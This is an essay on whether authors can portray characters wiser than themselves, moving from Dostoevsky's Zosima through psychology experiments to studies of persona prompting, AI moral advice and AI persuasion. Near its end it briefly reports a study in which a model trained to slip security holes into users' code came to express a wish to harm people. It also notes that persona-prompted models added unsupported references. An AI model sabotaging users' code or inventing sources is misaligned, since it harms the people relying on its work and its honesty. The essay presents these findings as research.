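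A single example can refute the claim that nobody can do something. Ivan makes a claim of this kind in the story he tells Alyosha, where the Grand Inquisitor, an old cardinal, accuses Christ of asking more than human beings can give. Dostoevsky told his editor that Ivan sincerely shared this view. Zosima is a good, direct reply to it, because he lives by Christ's commands and is neither stupid nor miserable. But no example could show that anything justifies a child's suffering, so Zosima hardly answers Ivan's argument about children. This may be why Dostoevsky's hopes and his doubts both seem justified.

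A good character in a novel doesn't prove that such a person could exist, just as a fictional runner doesn't prove that anyone can run a four-minute mile, so evidence has to come from outside the novel. Dostoevsky seems to have recognised this. He insisted to his editor that Zosima, the monk in *The Brothers Karamazov*, was true as a reality as well as an ideal, and he named a saint and two bishops who had shared Zosima's unlimited and naive hopes for Russia.

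### Pointing at a good person

Dostoevsky could name these men without being able to say exactly what made them holy. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks this is how people normally learn what goodness is. In *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017) she adapts an idea about words that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. People talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew any chemistry. They could not define it correctly, but they could point to rivers and rain, and by "water" they meant whatever was the same stuff. Chemists later discovered that the stuff people had been calling water was H₂O.

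Zagzebski thinks that "good person" works in a similar way, with admiration doing the pointing:

1. People admire certain others and feel drawn to imitate them.
2. They reflect on this admiration and compare it with other people's. Those whom they still admire are moral exemplars.
3. A good person is a person *like that*. A virtue is a trait that people admire in exemplars on reflection, and a good life is the kind of life that exemplars want.
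4. Biographies, stories and psychological research can then reveal what exemplars have in common, as chemistry did for water.

If she is right, an author can portray goodness by copying an exemplar, without possessing or understanding goodness. Besides the sermons of Tikhon of Zadonsk, Dostoevsky used a travel book by a monk called Parfeny for Zosima's way of telling a story. In an introduction to Gide's *Dostoevsky*, the novelist Arnold Bennett wrote that Dostoevsky had "various and distressing personal defects", but that his humanity and wisdom were unique and doubtless came from the Jesus of the Sermon on the Mount. According to *Pobedonostsev His Life and Thought*, Pobedonostsev began claiming a part in Dostoevsky's achievements, especially *The Brothers Karamazov*, soon after the novelist died.

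Copying becomes difficult when the character has to do something the model never did, because an author who doesn't know what makes the model good can't tell which features matter. Auden imagined a man who grows his hair and beard, puts on a white robe and rides into town on a donkey. Anyone would take him for a madman or a fake, although he has copied Christ in every visible detail. Auden concluded that Christians can follow Christ but can't imitate him, and that they can't look up the answer to a moral problem in the Gospels. Zagzebski could reply that the man has copied the wrong features, and that step 4 is supposed to identify the right ones. But the comparison with chemistry is optimistic here, because nobody has yet found anything in saints as definite as H₂O.

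A worse problem is that people also admire frauds. Zagzebski discusses three exemplars at length: Confucius; Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer worker who hid Jews from the Nazis; and Jean Vanier, the Canadian founder of L'Arche, a network of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. In 2020, a year after Vanier's death, an inquiry published by L'Arche found that he had sexually abused at least six women, often while acting as their spiritual guide. A later commission put the number at 25 or more. Thoughtful people had admired Vanier for half a century, and many of them had known him well.

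Zagzebski's theory can accommodate the Vanier case. Miners have often mistaken pyrite for gold, but "gold" still meant gold, because most of their samples were genuine and the mistakes could be corrected. People also stopped admiring Vanier when they learned what he had done, so their admiration did respond to evidence. This seems a good defence of her account of what moral words mean, but it is less useful to an author who has to choose a model now. An assayer can test a nugget in ways that don't depend on how it looks, but an author who relies on admiration alone has no such test. Frauds also set out to deceive, and a gift for winning admiration makes them more likely to be taken for exemplars.

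The Church Life Journal's *Dostoevsky's Literary Burden of Representing Saints* argues that Dostoevsky makes readers choose between good and evil on the basis of ambiguous signs. When Zosima dies, many people at the monastery expect a miracle, because they believe that a saint's body doesn't decay. His begins to smell within a day. His enemies are delighted and recall that he used to eat cherry jam with his tea, and some of his friends begin to waver. Admirers and enemies alike are judging him by things that have nothing to do with whether he was good.

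An author who copies a fraud may still create a good character. A novelist who based a saint on Vanier in 2010 would have used his books, his reputation and his life among disabled people, and the character would have had the virtues that Vanier only seemed to have. But the novelist might also have copied Vanier's way of guiding his followers, which was intimate, demanded their trust, and gave him the means to abuse them. Zosima has similar authority as an elder, because a novice who chooses an elder gives up his own will to him completely. Early in the novel, the narrator warns that this practice can lead to pride and bondage instead of humility and freedom.

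## Whether imagining a wiser person improves the reasoning of the one who imagines

An author writing a sage's lines has no sage to consult and must imagine what one would say. A novice in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* is in a similar position after the elder Zosima dies. He can no longer take his difficulties to Zosima and do as he is told, so he can only ask himself what Zosima would have said. If people give better answers when they imagine someone wiser giving them, an author can write above their ordinary level without copying anybody.

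Imagining a wiser person could improve reasoning in two ways. People may have better judgement than they normally use, and imagining a sage may get them to use it. An author could then write a character who is always as wise as the author is at their wisest, which is roughly what Lewis thought the best authors do with goodness. Or the act of imagining might produce judgement that the author never had, and the character could then be wiser than the author has ever been.

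### Talking to someone who isn't there

The psychologists Ursula Staudinger and Paul Baltes measured wisdom by asking people to think aloud about a problem in an invented person's life, such as a fifteen-year-old girl wanting to get married immediately. Trained raters scored the recorded answers on five criteria, including knowledge of life, tolerance of other people's values and awareness of uncertainty. In *Interactive Minds*, Staudinger and Baltes (1996) took a baseline score and then tried five settings with different proportions of conversation and solitary thought. Some people discussed the problem with someone they knew before answering, while others imagined discussing it with a person of their choice.

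Real conversation helped most when people also had time afterwards to think alone. In a 2000 review, Baltes and Staudinger reported that conversation followed by time alone and imagined conversation each produced a gain of almost one standard deviation. That would move an average respondent past about four-fifths of the people answering unaided.

The improvement must have come from what the respondents already had in their minds, since an imagined friend can't give them new facts. Some of it may have been the friend's opinions, remembered from real conversations. The scoring may also have exaggerated the gain, because it rewards people for seeing a problem from several sides, and imagining someone else's opinion gives them one more side to mention. The scores do agree well with ordinary people's ratings of the same answers (a correlation of 0.79), and people whom others nominate as wise tend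 to score near the top. So the answers are convincing, but nobody followed the advice to see how it turned out.

The respondents also chose whom to talk to. They may well have picked someone sensible, but Staudinger and Baltes did not test whether a wiser companion gives better results than an ordinary one.

### Other people's troubles

King Solomon was famous for judging other people's problems wisely, but his decisions in his own life helped ruin his kingdom. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, tested whether most people also reason more wisely about others' problems than their own. They asked 104 students with steady partners to imagine that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had confessed to sleeping with a close friend. The students then answered questions about four parts of wise reasoning: recognising what they didn't know, looking for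 a compromise, considering other people's perspectives, and seeing that events could unfold in several ways. Those who had thought about their friend's problem scored about one standard deviation higher than those who had thought about their own.

In a second experiment, 120 students thought about their own betrayal, some using "I" and "me" and others using their own name and "he" or "she". The second group scored higher than the first, and about as well as people thinking about a friend's trouble. The benefit was smaller in a third experiment, in which 469 American adults thought about a betrayal by a friend or relative. There it accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in scores. People aged 60 to 80 did no better than people aged 20 to 40.

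In all three experiments, people reasoned more even-handedly about someone else's trouble than about their own. The evidence that a change of pronoun removes this difference is much weaker. When Grossmann and Kross pooled the later experiments, the remaining gap was small, but the margin of error ran from about one standard deviation in one direction to more than one in the other.

The questions are a bigger worry. Most of them asked people to rate their own thinking, such as how much they had considered the other people's perspectives, which is easy to overrate. Only the number of possible outcomes came from independent judges. The scale also treats willingness to compromise as wise. Compromise is easy to recommend to a friend, but someone whose partner has just slept with their close friend may be right not to want it. All the betrayals were also hypothetical.

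Even so, the basic finding is encouraging for authors, because a character's troubles always belong to someone else. In October 1866, less than a year before his own losses at the tables, Dostoevsky dictated *The Gambler*, a short novel about a man whom roulette is destroying. He could evidently see the folly clearly in a character. This distance may partly explain why Booth's implied author is superior to the real one.

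How the author imagines the character may also matter. In the third experiment, younger adults who imagined themselves in their friend's position scored lower than those who considered the friend from outside. The difference did not appear among older adults or in the second experiment, so it is only weak evidence against imagining a character too much from the inside.

### Advice from Sigmund Freud

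In *Conversations between self and self as Sigmund Freud*, Osimo, Pizarro and colleagues (2015) had men advise themselves as Freud in virtual reality. Each man wore a headset and a suit that tracked his movements. In a virtual copy of his own body, he described a personal problem to Freud, who sat across the room. He then switched into Freud's body, watched a replay of himself describing the problem, and gave advice. Back in his own body, he heard Freud give this advice in a slightly deeper version of his own voice. He could switch back and forth for as long as he liked.

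Twelve men did this twice, a week apart, once with Freud as the counsellor and once with a second copy of themselves. Their mood improved both times, but more with Freud, by about 0.8 of a point on a nine-point happiness scale. Ten other men had a Freud whose body didn't follow their movements, so they felt less strongly that they were him. This made no significant difference on the main mood questionnaire, although the men who felt most strongly that Freud's body was their own tended to improve more.

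The sample of twelve men was very small, and they had good reason to expect Freud to help. The researchers had asked each man to choose a problem he would discuss with Freud, and a large picture of Freud hung on the laboratory wall. The problems were also mild, because the researchers turned away anyone who chose a distressing one. Most importantly for an author, they measured how the men felt but did not assess the advice, and even bad advice can make people feel better.

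The published conversations give some idea of the quality of the advice. One man complained that his boss spoke to him rudely. Speaking as Freud, he suggested telling the boss so, and as himself he answered that he had tried. As Freud again, he wondered whether he had done something to upset the boss first. Osimo and colleagues suggest that he may have known this already but could say it only as the counsellor. In the other conversation, Freud gives a man who misses an absent friend the sound but ordinary advice not to live in the past.

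Mel Slater, who led the research, told Inverse that a later study had shown "specifically that it is the body swapping that matters". The comparison group in that study talked to a virtual Freud who gave prepared replies. People who swapped bodies advised themselves, so their adviser knew their problem intimately. This might explain their advantage, whatever the adviser looked like.

The researchers wrote that putting someone in Albert Einstein's body would not make that person an expert on general relativity. They thought personal problems were different because people already know all the relevant facts about their own lives and may only need to step back from them.

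### Five minutes as a professor

Some psychologists had claimed that imagining being someone else could improve performance even on questions of fact. In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people who had spent a few minutes imagining life as a professor did better on a quiz than people who had imagined being a football hooligan. The first group got 55.6% of the answers right and the second got 42.5%, a difference of 2.6 questions out of 20. The researchers proposed that thinking about professors activates ideas connected with intelligence, which then affect behaviour. More than 800 later publications cited the study.

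O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment with Dijksterhuis's help. Students at 23 laboratories spent five minutes writing about themselves as if they were a typical professor or a typical hooligan, then answered 30 general-knowledge questions. This is about as close as psychologists have come to testing an author who writes in the voice of a cleverer character. Among 4,493 students, those who imagined being professors scored 0.14 of a percentage point higher than those who imagined being hooligans, or about one twenty-fifth of a question. Adding the 17 laboratories that had recruited too few men or women reduced the difference to almost exactly zero.

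If the effect exists, it is too small to be of any use to a novelist. Many of the students suspected that the writing and the quiz were connected, which could have spoiled the effect, so defenders of the original claim can point to the third who saw no link. In that group, those who had written about professors scored 2.3 points higher. But that is well under one question in 30, and the researchers looked for it only after the main result showed no effect. When they used all 40 laboratories, the difference shrank to 1.2 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

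The quiz tested memory, and imagining being a professor can't help people recall facts they never learned. A fairer test of cleverness would use puzzles that people can solve with effort but usually give up on, because someone playing a professor might keep trying for longer. People may also not think of a typical professor as especially wise. The replication is strong evidence that impersonating a knowledgeable person doesn't make people more knowledgeable, but much weaker evidence about its effect on their judgement.

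### Characters who seem to decide for themselves

Many novelists would say these experiments miss what happens when they write, because their characters come up with things the novelists didn't plan. The psychologist Marjorie Taylor and her colleagues interviewed 50 fiction writers for a 2003 article, and 46 of them described some experience of characters acting independently. In a survey that John Foxwell and colleagues published in 2020, 63% of 181 authors at the Edinburgh book festival said they heard their characters' voices, and 61% said characters could act of their own accord.

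There is no reason to doubt that the writers were describing a real experience, but an idea can arrive unbidden and still be poor. People in dreams also say things the dreamer didn't expect, and most of these turn out to be nonsense. Deep Blue's surprising moves deserved respect because of its record, and nobody has a similar record for the independent suggestions of fictional characters.

Writers are also more likely to remember the surprises they kept than the ones they cut. If a character refuses to get on a train and the book is better for it, the novelist tells the story at festivals, but if the refusal leads nowhere, the novelist cuts the chapter and forgets it. Neither survey attempted the comparison needed to show that characters have better judgement than their authors. Researchers would have to collect the characters' suggestions as they arrived, mix them with the authors' deliberate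 ideas, and ask readers who didn't know the source of each to compare them.

Vladimir Nabokov told an interviewer that his characters were galley slaves. He wrote very clever ones, so experiencing characters as independent doesn't seem to be necessary for writing clever ones either.

### Telling a language model that it is an expert

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, with and without an opening line such as "You are an expert in physics". Users have added such lines since soon after ChatGPT appeared, believing that the lines improve the answers. Researchers call the assigned role a persona.

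In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Savir Basil, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton business school tested the belief on six models with graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Expert personas generally made no reliable difference to accuracy, while telling a model that it was a layperson or a small child generally reduced it. Evidently models, like authors, can imitate ignorance more easily than knowledge they lack.

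*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly more favourable results from tests of nine models on 27 sets of questions in subjects such as law, history and algebra. An expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the sets, depending on the model and the kind of expert. One large model, Llama-3.1-70B, did better on 37% of the sets when it played a specialist in the topic of each question, and worse on none.

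But the same models also reacted to details that should not matter. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues told them they were named Gustavo or Yumi, or that their favourite colour was green, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. They chose to report the worst result from each group of names or colours, so a typical name does less harm. Still, if a favourite colour can change how well a model does algebra, the few extra points it gains when told it is an expert may have little to do with expertise.

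Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that telling a model to answer as an expert lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short description of the expert and to 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice when it had no persona. When told to answer as a mathematics expert, it claimed that nine of the 36 rolls come to less than 3, when only one does. Longer descriptions may partly explain why these results are worse than those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who usually described the expert in just a few words.

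Expert personas did help the models Hu and colleagues tested write better-organised answers and better match the tone a user wanted. When the models played a "safety monitor", they refused 70.9% of the harmful requests in one test, up from 53.2%. That is a real change in conduct, although a model could also score higher by refusing more requests of every kind.

The fullest comparison of manner and substance comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned a role, such as a cardiologist writing a guideline on heart failure for an emergency department. They made a second version of each request without the role and gave both to eight models, with the same explicit instructions about form, for instance to use no commas. Another model graded the answers against a checklist,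 and a simple program checked the instructions about form. Five of the models changed as follows when they had a role, in percentage points of each scale:

| Model | Depth of expertise | Correctness | Following explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |
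| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |

All eight models became much worse at following instructions. Perhaps a model playing a cardiologist imitates the guidelines cardiologists write, which contain commas. Most of the models also gave answers that the grader, another language model, rated as more expert. The grader didn't look anything up, so the first two columns show only how expert and correct the answers seemed to it. Ji and colleagues also report that personas led models to add more unsupported details, such as references that may not exist. Their figures show only a small effect, and two of the eight models added slightly fewer. But a made-up reference can make an answer look more expert while making it less trustworthy.

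### Ability added or ability released

None of these experiments shows a role supplying something that the person or model lacked. People who spent five minutes imagining themselves as professors knew no more than those who imagined themselves as hooligans, and models told they were experts mostly knew no more than before. The gains appeared where the person or model already had the necessary material, such as people's knowledge of their own lives. Hu and colleagues found that a safety monitor persona made ordinary models refuse more harmful requests. Two other models had stopped refusing after further training on worked examples of reasoning, and they refused none of the harmful requests with or without the persona. The researchers conclude that a persona "can only amplify behaviors that survived the training".

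So role-play probably draws out existing ability rather than adding to it. This also explains why expert personas do so little for a model's accuracy. Post-training has already taught the Assistant to answer as correctly as it can, so a persona has little left to bring out. People, by contrast, regularly fail to use judgement they have, especially when they are hurt or have something to lose.

Releasing ability an author already has can still improve their reasoning a great deal. The man with the rude boss gave himself advice, found a fault in it, and had a better idea on his second attempt. An author can do this for months, building on each improved answer, and may reach an idea that would never have come in a single sitting. It would then be hard to say how much the role, the time and the revision each contributed. The same difficulty arises when a model rewrites its own answers to ethical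 dilemmas.

Imagining a wiser person should help authors most when their own interests or temper keep them from a wise answer, and least when they lack an idea, as Dostoevsky lacked an argument that answered Ivan's.

It is also unclear whether the imagined person has to be wise. Staudinger and Baltes let people choose their companion, Grossmann and Kross had them think about a friend or use their own name, and Osimo and colleagues compared Freud only with a copy of the participant. Any change of viewpoint might have helped as much. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the two reasoning models they tested. Almost every persona improved the models' performance on reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert was hardly better than one picked at random. If people are similar, an author stuck on a sage's reply might get as much help from imagining what a very different character,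 such as Sancho Panza, would say.

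## Whether readers can tell a wiser character from one that only seems wiser

An author who tries out several voices for a sage's reply has to pick one. If one reply is wiser than the author's usual opinions, the author still has to recognise that it is. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises the same difficulty when he asks how a person who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The person would have to judge whether the man's statements about health and disease are true and whether his treatments are right, and only someone with medical knowledge can do that. Socrates concludes that only practitioners of an art can recognise others who practise it.

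If the same is true of wisdom, an author could spend years on a sage's reply and then throw away the best version. But Socrates seems too pessimistic even about medicine, since a patient who doesn't understand how bones heal can still tell, a few months later, whether he can walk.

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what a layperson can do when two experts disagree. The layperson can listen to them argue, find out what other experts think, compare their credentials, look for signs of bias, and check how often each has been right before. Goldman thought past record might be the best guide, because some expert claims eventually become easy to check. For example, a layperson who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day an expert predicted.

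Moral advice rarely gets a test like that. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls the result the credentials problem. Moral experts don't need anyone else's expertise, and other people can't tell whether the advice they get in a complicated case is correct, so they can't compile a record of an expert's past successes either. Asking more experts may not show which advice is correct. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early computer program that learned to give moral advice from the verdicts of one medical ethicist. It couldn't learn from two who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about principles and whole ethical frameworks as well as about cases.

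Cholbi also thinks that giving correct advice doesn't make someone a moral expert, since a person could give the advice and be indifferent to it. This suggests watching how advisers live, though Jean Vanier, the founder of L'Arche, seemed to live admirably for half a century while he was abusing women.

The credentials problem, the difficulty non-experts have in identifying moral experts, is worst in hard cases. Someone who sees a cardiologist may know no cardiology, but anyone who asks for moral advice already knows some morality. How much an author can do with readers' moral knowledge depends on the kind of wisdom the character is supposed to have.

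### Three kinds of better judgement

Some judgements that a reader would not have thought of look right as soon as someone states them. In the second book of Samuel, King David has slept with another man's wife and arranged for the man to die in battle. The prophet Nathan tells him about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David says that the rich man deserves to die, and Nathan replies that David is that man. David admits his guilt at once. He already accepted the principle, and Nathan only had to get him to apply it to himself.

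Other judgements look right only after reflection or experience. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Mr Knightley tells Emma that she was wrong to talk her friend Harriet out of marrying a farmer. Emma disagrees, for reasons that seem good to her, and takes most of the novel to see that he was right. A young reader may side with Emma, then agree with Mr Knightley when rereading the book at forty.

Some sound judgements also look wrong to readers for their whole lives. Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay, which he never published, arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, then a hanging offence. If a novelist had given this argument to a sage, most readers at the time would have thought the sage wicked. We can use this example only because opinion has changed since. Nobody can confidently name a present-day example, because they would already have to see that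 the judgement was right.

If an editor in 1785 had kept only those of the three replies that a panel of readers approved of, Nathan's would have passed easily, and Knightley's might have if the readers took their time. Bentham's would have failed, and after a few rounds the sage would never say anything that readers found shocking. A language model trained to grade replies by predicting readers' approval would have the same effect.

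The panel would also approve of some replies that only resemble wise ones. Livy tells how the common people of Rome walked out of the city in protest, and the senator Menenius Agrippa won them over with a fable. In the fable, the parts of the body refuse to feed the idle belly, then grow weak because the belly had been feeding them. The fable is as vivid as Nathan's, but it assumes that the senators nourish the people, which was roughly what the people were disputing.

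Readers can mistake a vague saying for one that takes experience to appreciate. According to Herodotus, the oracle at Delphi told King Croesus that if he attacked Persia he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost his own empire, but the oracle would have looked just as wise if he had won.

A devoted enough audience can approve of advice even when it seems wrong. The inquiry into Vanier found that he gave women mystical explanations for what he did to them. Someone who revered him might have taken her misgivings as a sign that she didn't yet understand.

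### How people rate moral advice from AI

Psychologists have studied how people judge moral advice, largely to compare language models with human advisers. The best-known study, by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), used 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead.

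Earlier studies found much the same. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed 404 people one question each, drawn from ten well-known columns, and they judged ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why certain acts are wrong or acceptable, without telling them who had written each one. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher than the human ones. But the human writers were undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style.

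The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more general objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He said that a person who reads a dilemma quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. If Marcus is right, the raters would have marked Appiah down for judgements like Knightley's.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly tested this with more qualified raters. Their first experiment, run in 2023, included 17 ethics scholars and clergy, 69 business students and 100 people from an online panel. The dilemmas had appeared in Appiah's column after GPT-4's release, and GPT-4 had one of his replies as a style example. People who rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale gave GPT-4 0.11 of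 a point more than Appiah, well within the margin of error. People who chose between the two preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The ethics experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them made that comparison, so their preference could easily be chance. They showed no sign of the strong preference for Appiah that Marcus's objection might lead one to expect.

In a second experiment with 642 people, some saw who had written each piece of advice and others didn't. Those who saw the labels chose GPT-4's advice 46.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who didn't. So how useful people said the advice was depended partly on who they were told had written it. A reader who is unsure of an argument may reasonably consider where it came from. But an author can attribute a speech to anyone, and calling the speaker a revered elder probably makes the speech seem wiser.

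Both models are long out of date, so these studies provide little evidence about how good AI advice is now. Because ratings were the only measure, they also can't show whether GPT-4o gave better advice than Appiah or only advice that people liked better. Researchers could test whether raters can tell the difference by planting a subtle moral mistake in a well-written answer, putting a sound judgement in a clumsy one, and seeing which answer raters prefer.

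### What persuasion measures

People can also follow advice they think is bad. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 or to a stranger online for $300. In their first experiment, with 189 people, those who read selfish advice rated its quality 39 out of 100, and those who read generous advice rated it 79. Yet each group's answers moved toward the advice it read. In a second experiment, selfish advice changed people's answers by 22 points on a 100-point scale and generous advice by 15, although people rated the selfish adviser as less trustworthy. An author who judges a sage's wisdom by how much the sage's advice influences people may therefore choose advice that readers think is bad.

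A large study of persuasion gives a stronger reason for caution. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

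The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI moved them about 13. 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, which included seeing what the AI would have said in their place, and they then moved people 9.7 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

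The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly that length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages are too few to make much of that gap, but the share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

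Persuasive advice can still be wise, and some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders. But the researchers chose which proposal the AI argued for, so its success isn't evidence that the proposal was good. And if an author kept the replies that persuaded the most readers, the resulting character would probably talk a lot.

### Reasons and consistency

A reader who can't trust a general impression of a character's wisdom can still examine the character's reasons, as Watson does with Holmes. In *Why moral expertise needs moral theory*, Cholbi argues that moral experts need theoretical knowledge to counsel people who aren't experts. An adviser who could say only "sell it to your uncle" would give the listener no reasons to check.

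Listeners may not check, however. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with advice as long as it seems good enough. In their third experiment, an AI adviser recommended the selfish option to 663 people. It gave sensible reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards selfishness, and adding sensible reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way.

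People may have been less careless than that suggests. The version without reasons restated the dilemma, including the $300, which is the main reason for breaking the promise. The sensible reasons, such as that another $100 would be useful, added little that people couldn't have thought of themselves. So the experiment shows that people reject nonsense, but it hardly tests whether they can tell a good reason from a slightly worse one.

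The second experiment is harder to explain away, because it concerned the kind of evidence Goldman thought most useful. Some of the 490 participants first received a run of terrible advice from the AI, which told one person to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. These participants rated the adviser far lower than the others did, but its next piece of advice, which was sensibly written, influenced them just as much as it influenced the others.

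Checking an adviser's consistency can expose a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer, because an adviser who answers the same question in two different ways must be wrong at least once. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* treats consistency as a minimum requirement for a reliable adviser. ChatGPT failed to meet it in 2023 but influenced people anyway. Later models have had subtler faults. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes tests in which models favoured doing nothing over acting, more strongly than people do. They also had a bias between "yes" and "no" that people don't show, so rewording a question could change the advice. A single answer can hide such faults, and Maier, one of the researchers, warned that advice which seems compelling may not be sound.

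Advice can also change when a company replaces the model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, though this doesn't show which version was right. More utilitarian advice gives more weight to the total good an action does and less to individual rights.

An author can test a sage's consistency by putting one case to the character in several wordings, or by swapping the people in it. The test would expose a sage who seems wise only because of atmosphere. It wouldn't expose a consistent fanatic, and a wise character might fail it for treating two cases differently because of something the author can't see. The test can also support an unpopular judgement, as when Bentham asked what harm sex between men did to anyone, a question his readers were used to asking about other crimes.

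### Consequences and converts

Outcomes tell us less about whether moral advice was good than about whether a broken leg was treated well. In Austen's *Persuasion*, Anne Elliot breaks off her engagement to a naval officer because an older friend, Lady Russell, thinks it imprudent. Eight years later he comes back rich and still unmarried, and the advice looks like a mistake. If his ship had gone down, the advice would have looked sensible. Anne herself thinks that whether it was good or bad may have depended only on how things turned out. In a novel the author decides how things turn out, so the outcome is no evidence that a character's advice was wise.

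A record of many cases would be better evidence, as it is when judging surgeons. Companies whose models advise millions of people could perhaps collect one, although people who take advice differ from those who ignore it. Someone would also have to decide which outcomes count as good. A lost job is easy to judge, but a marriage that lasted or a promise that someone sacrificed a lot to keep is much harder.

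That leaves people who disagreed at first and later changed their minds. Their approval seems worth more than that of people who liked the advice from the start, because the advice didn't just repeat what they already believed. But a change of mind straight after a conversation is weak evidence of wisdom, since an AI can win over nearly half of the people who opposed a position it was assigned. Most of these changes also fade with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, a median of ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

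A lasting opinion isn't necessarily right either, since people also hold on to mistakes. If equally skilled persuaders argued opposite sides of a question to similar people, and only one side's converts kept their new view for years, that would be stronger evidence that the view was right. The converts would also need to be free of the adviser's influence by then. Vanier's followers endorsed him for decades, but they did so inside a community he had founded.

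Bentham's essay has had this sort of endorsement on a large scale. Parliament legalised sex between men in private in England and Wales in 1967, with restrictions, and the essay finally appeared in print in 1978. Much of the public was opposed at first, but most people in Britain now agree with him. The change may reflect insight rather than fashion, because people came round after hearing both sides for a long time, and many of them after getting to know gay men. An editor in 1785 could not have had this evidence, which took about two centuries to emerge.

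## Whether a written character can guide an AI more capable than its authors

Companies that write characters for AI systems can't wait two centuries to learn whether they wrote them well. A company can also keep training the model that plays the Assistant until it outperforms everyone who helped describe the character, whereas Zosima stays as Dostoevsky wrote him. The description might still guide the model, much as parents can bring up a child who turns out cleverer than they are, or it might help only in situations that its authors could imagine.

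### Values from people, capability from training

The hopeful view draws on what Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic call the persona selection model. On this account, post-training selects one of the many characters a model learned to write in pretraining and refines it into the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, so training the model to give a certain reply should make the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

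This would explain some odd results. Researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code when users asked for programming help, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Malice is one likely reason for sabotaging someone's program, and malicious characters do other bad things too. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

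A critic told Marks he could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than wicked, so a model that stayed harmless would also have fitted the theory. Marks answered that the security holes in the training examples were too blatant to look like accidents. The critic admitted that the birds were harder to explain away, but still thought surprising predictions made in advance would be much better evidence. That seems right, and most of the evidence so far consists of explanations for results people already knew.

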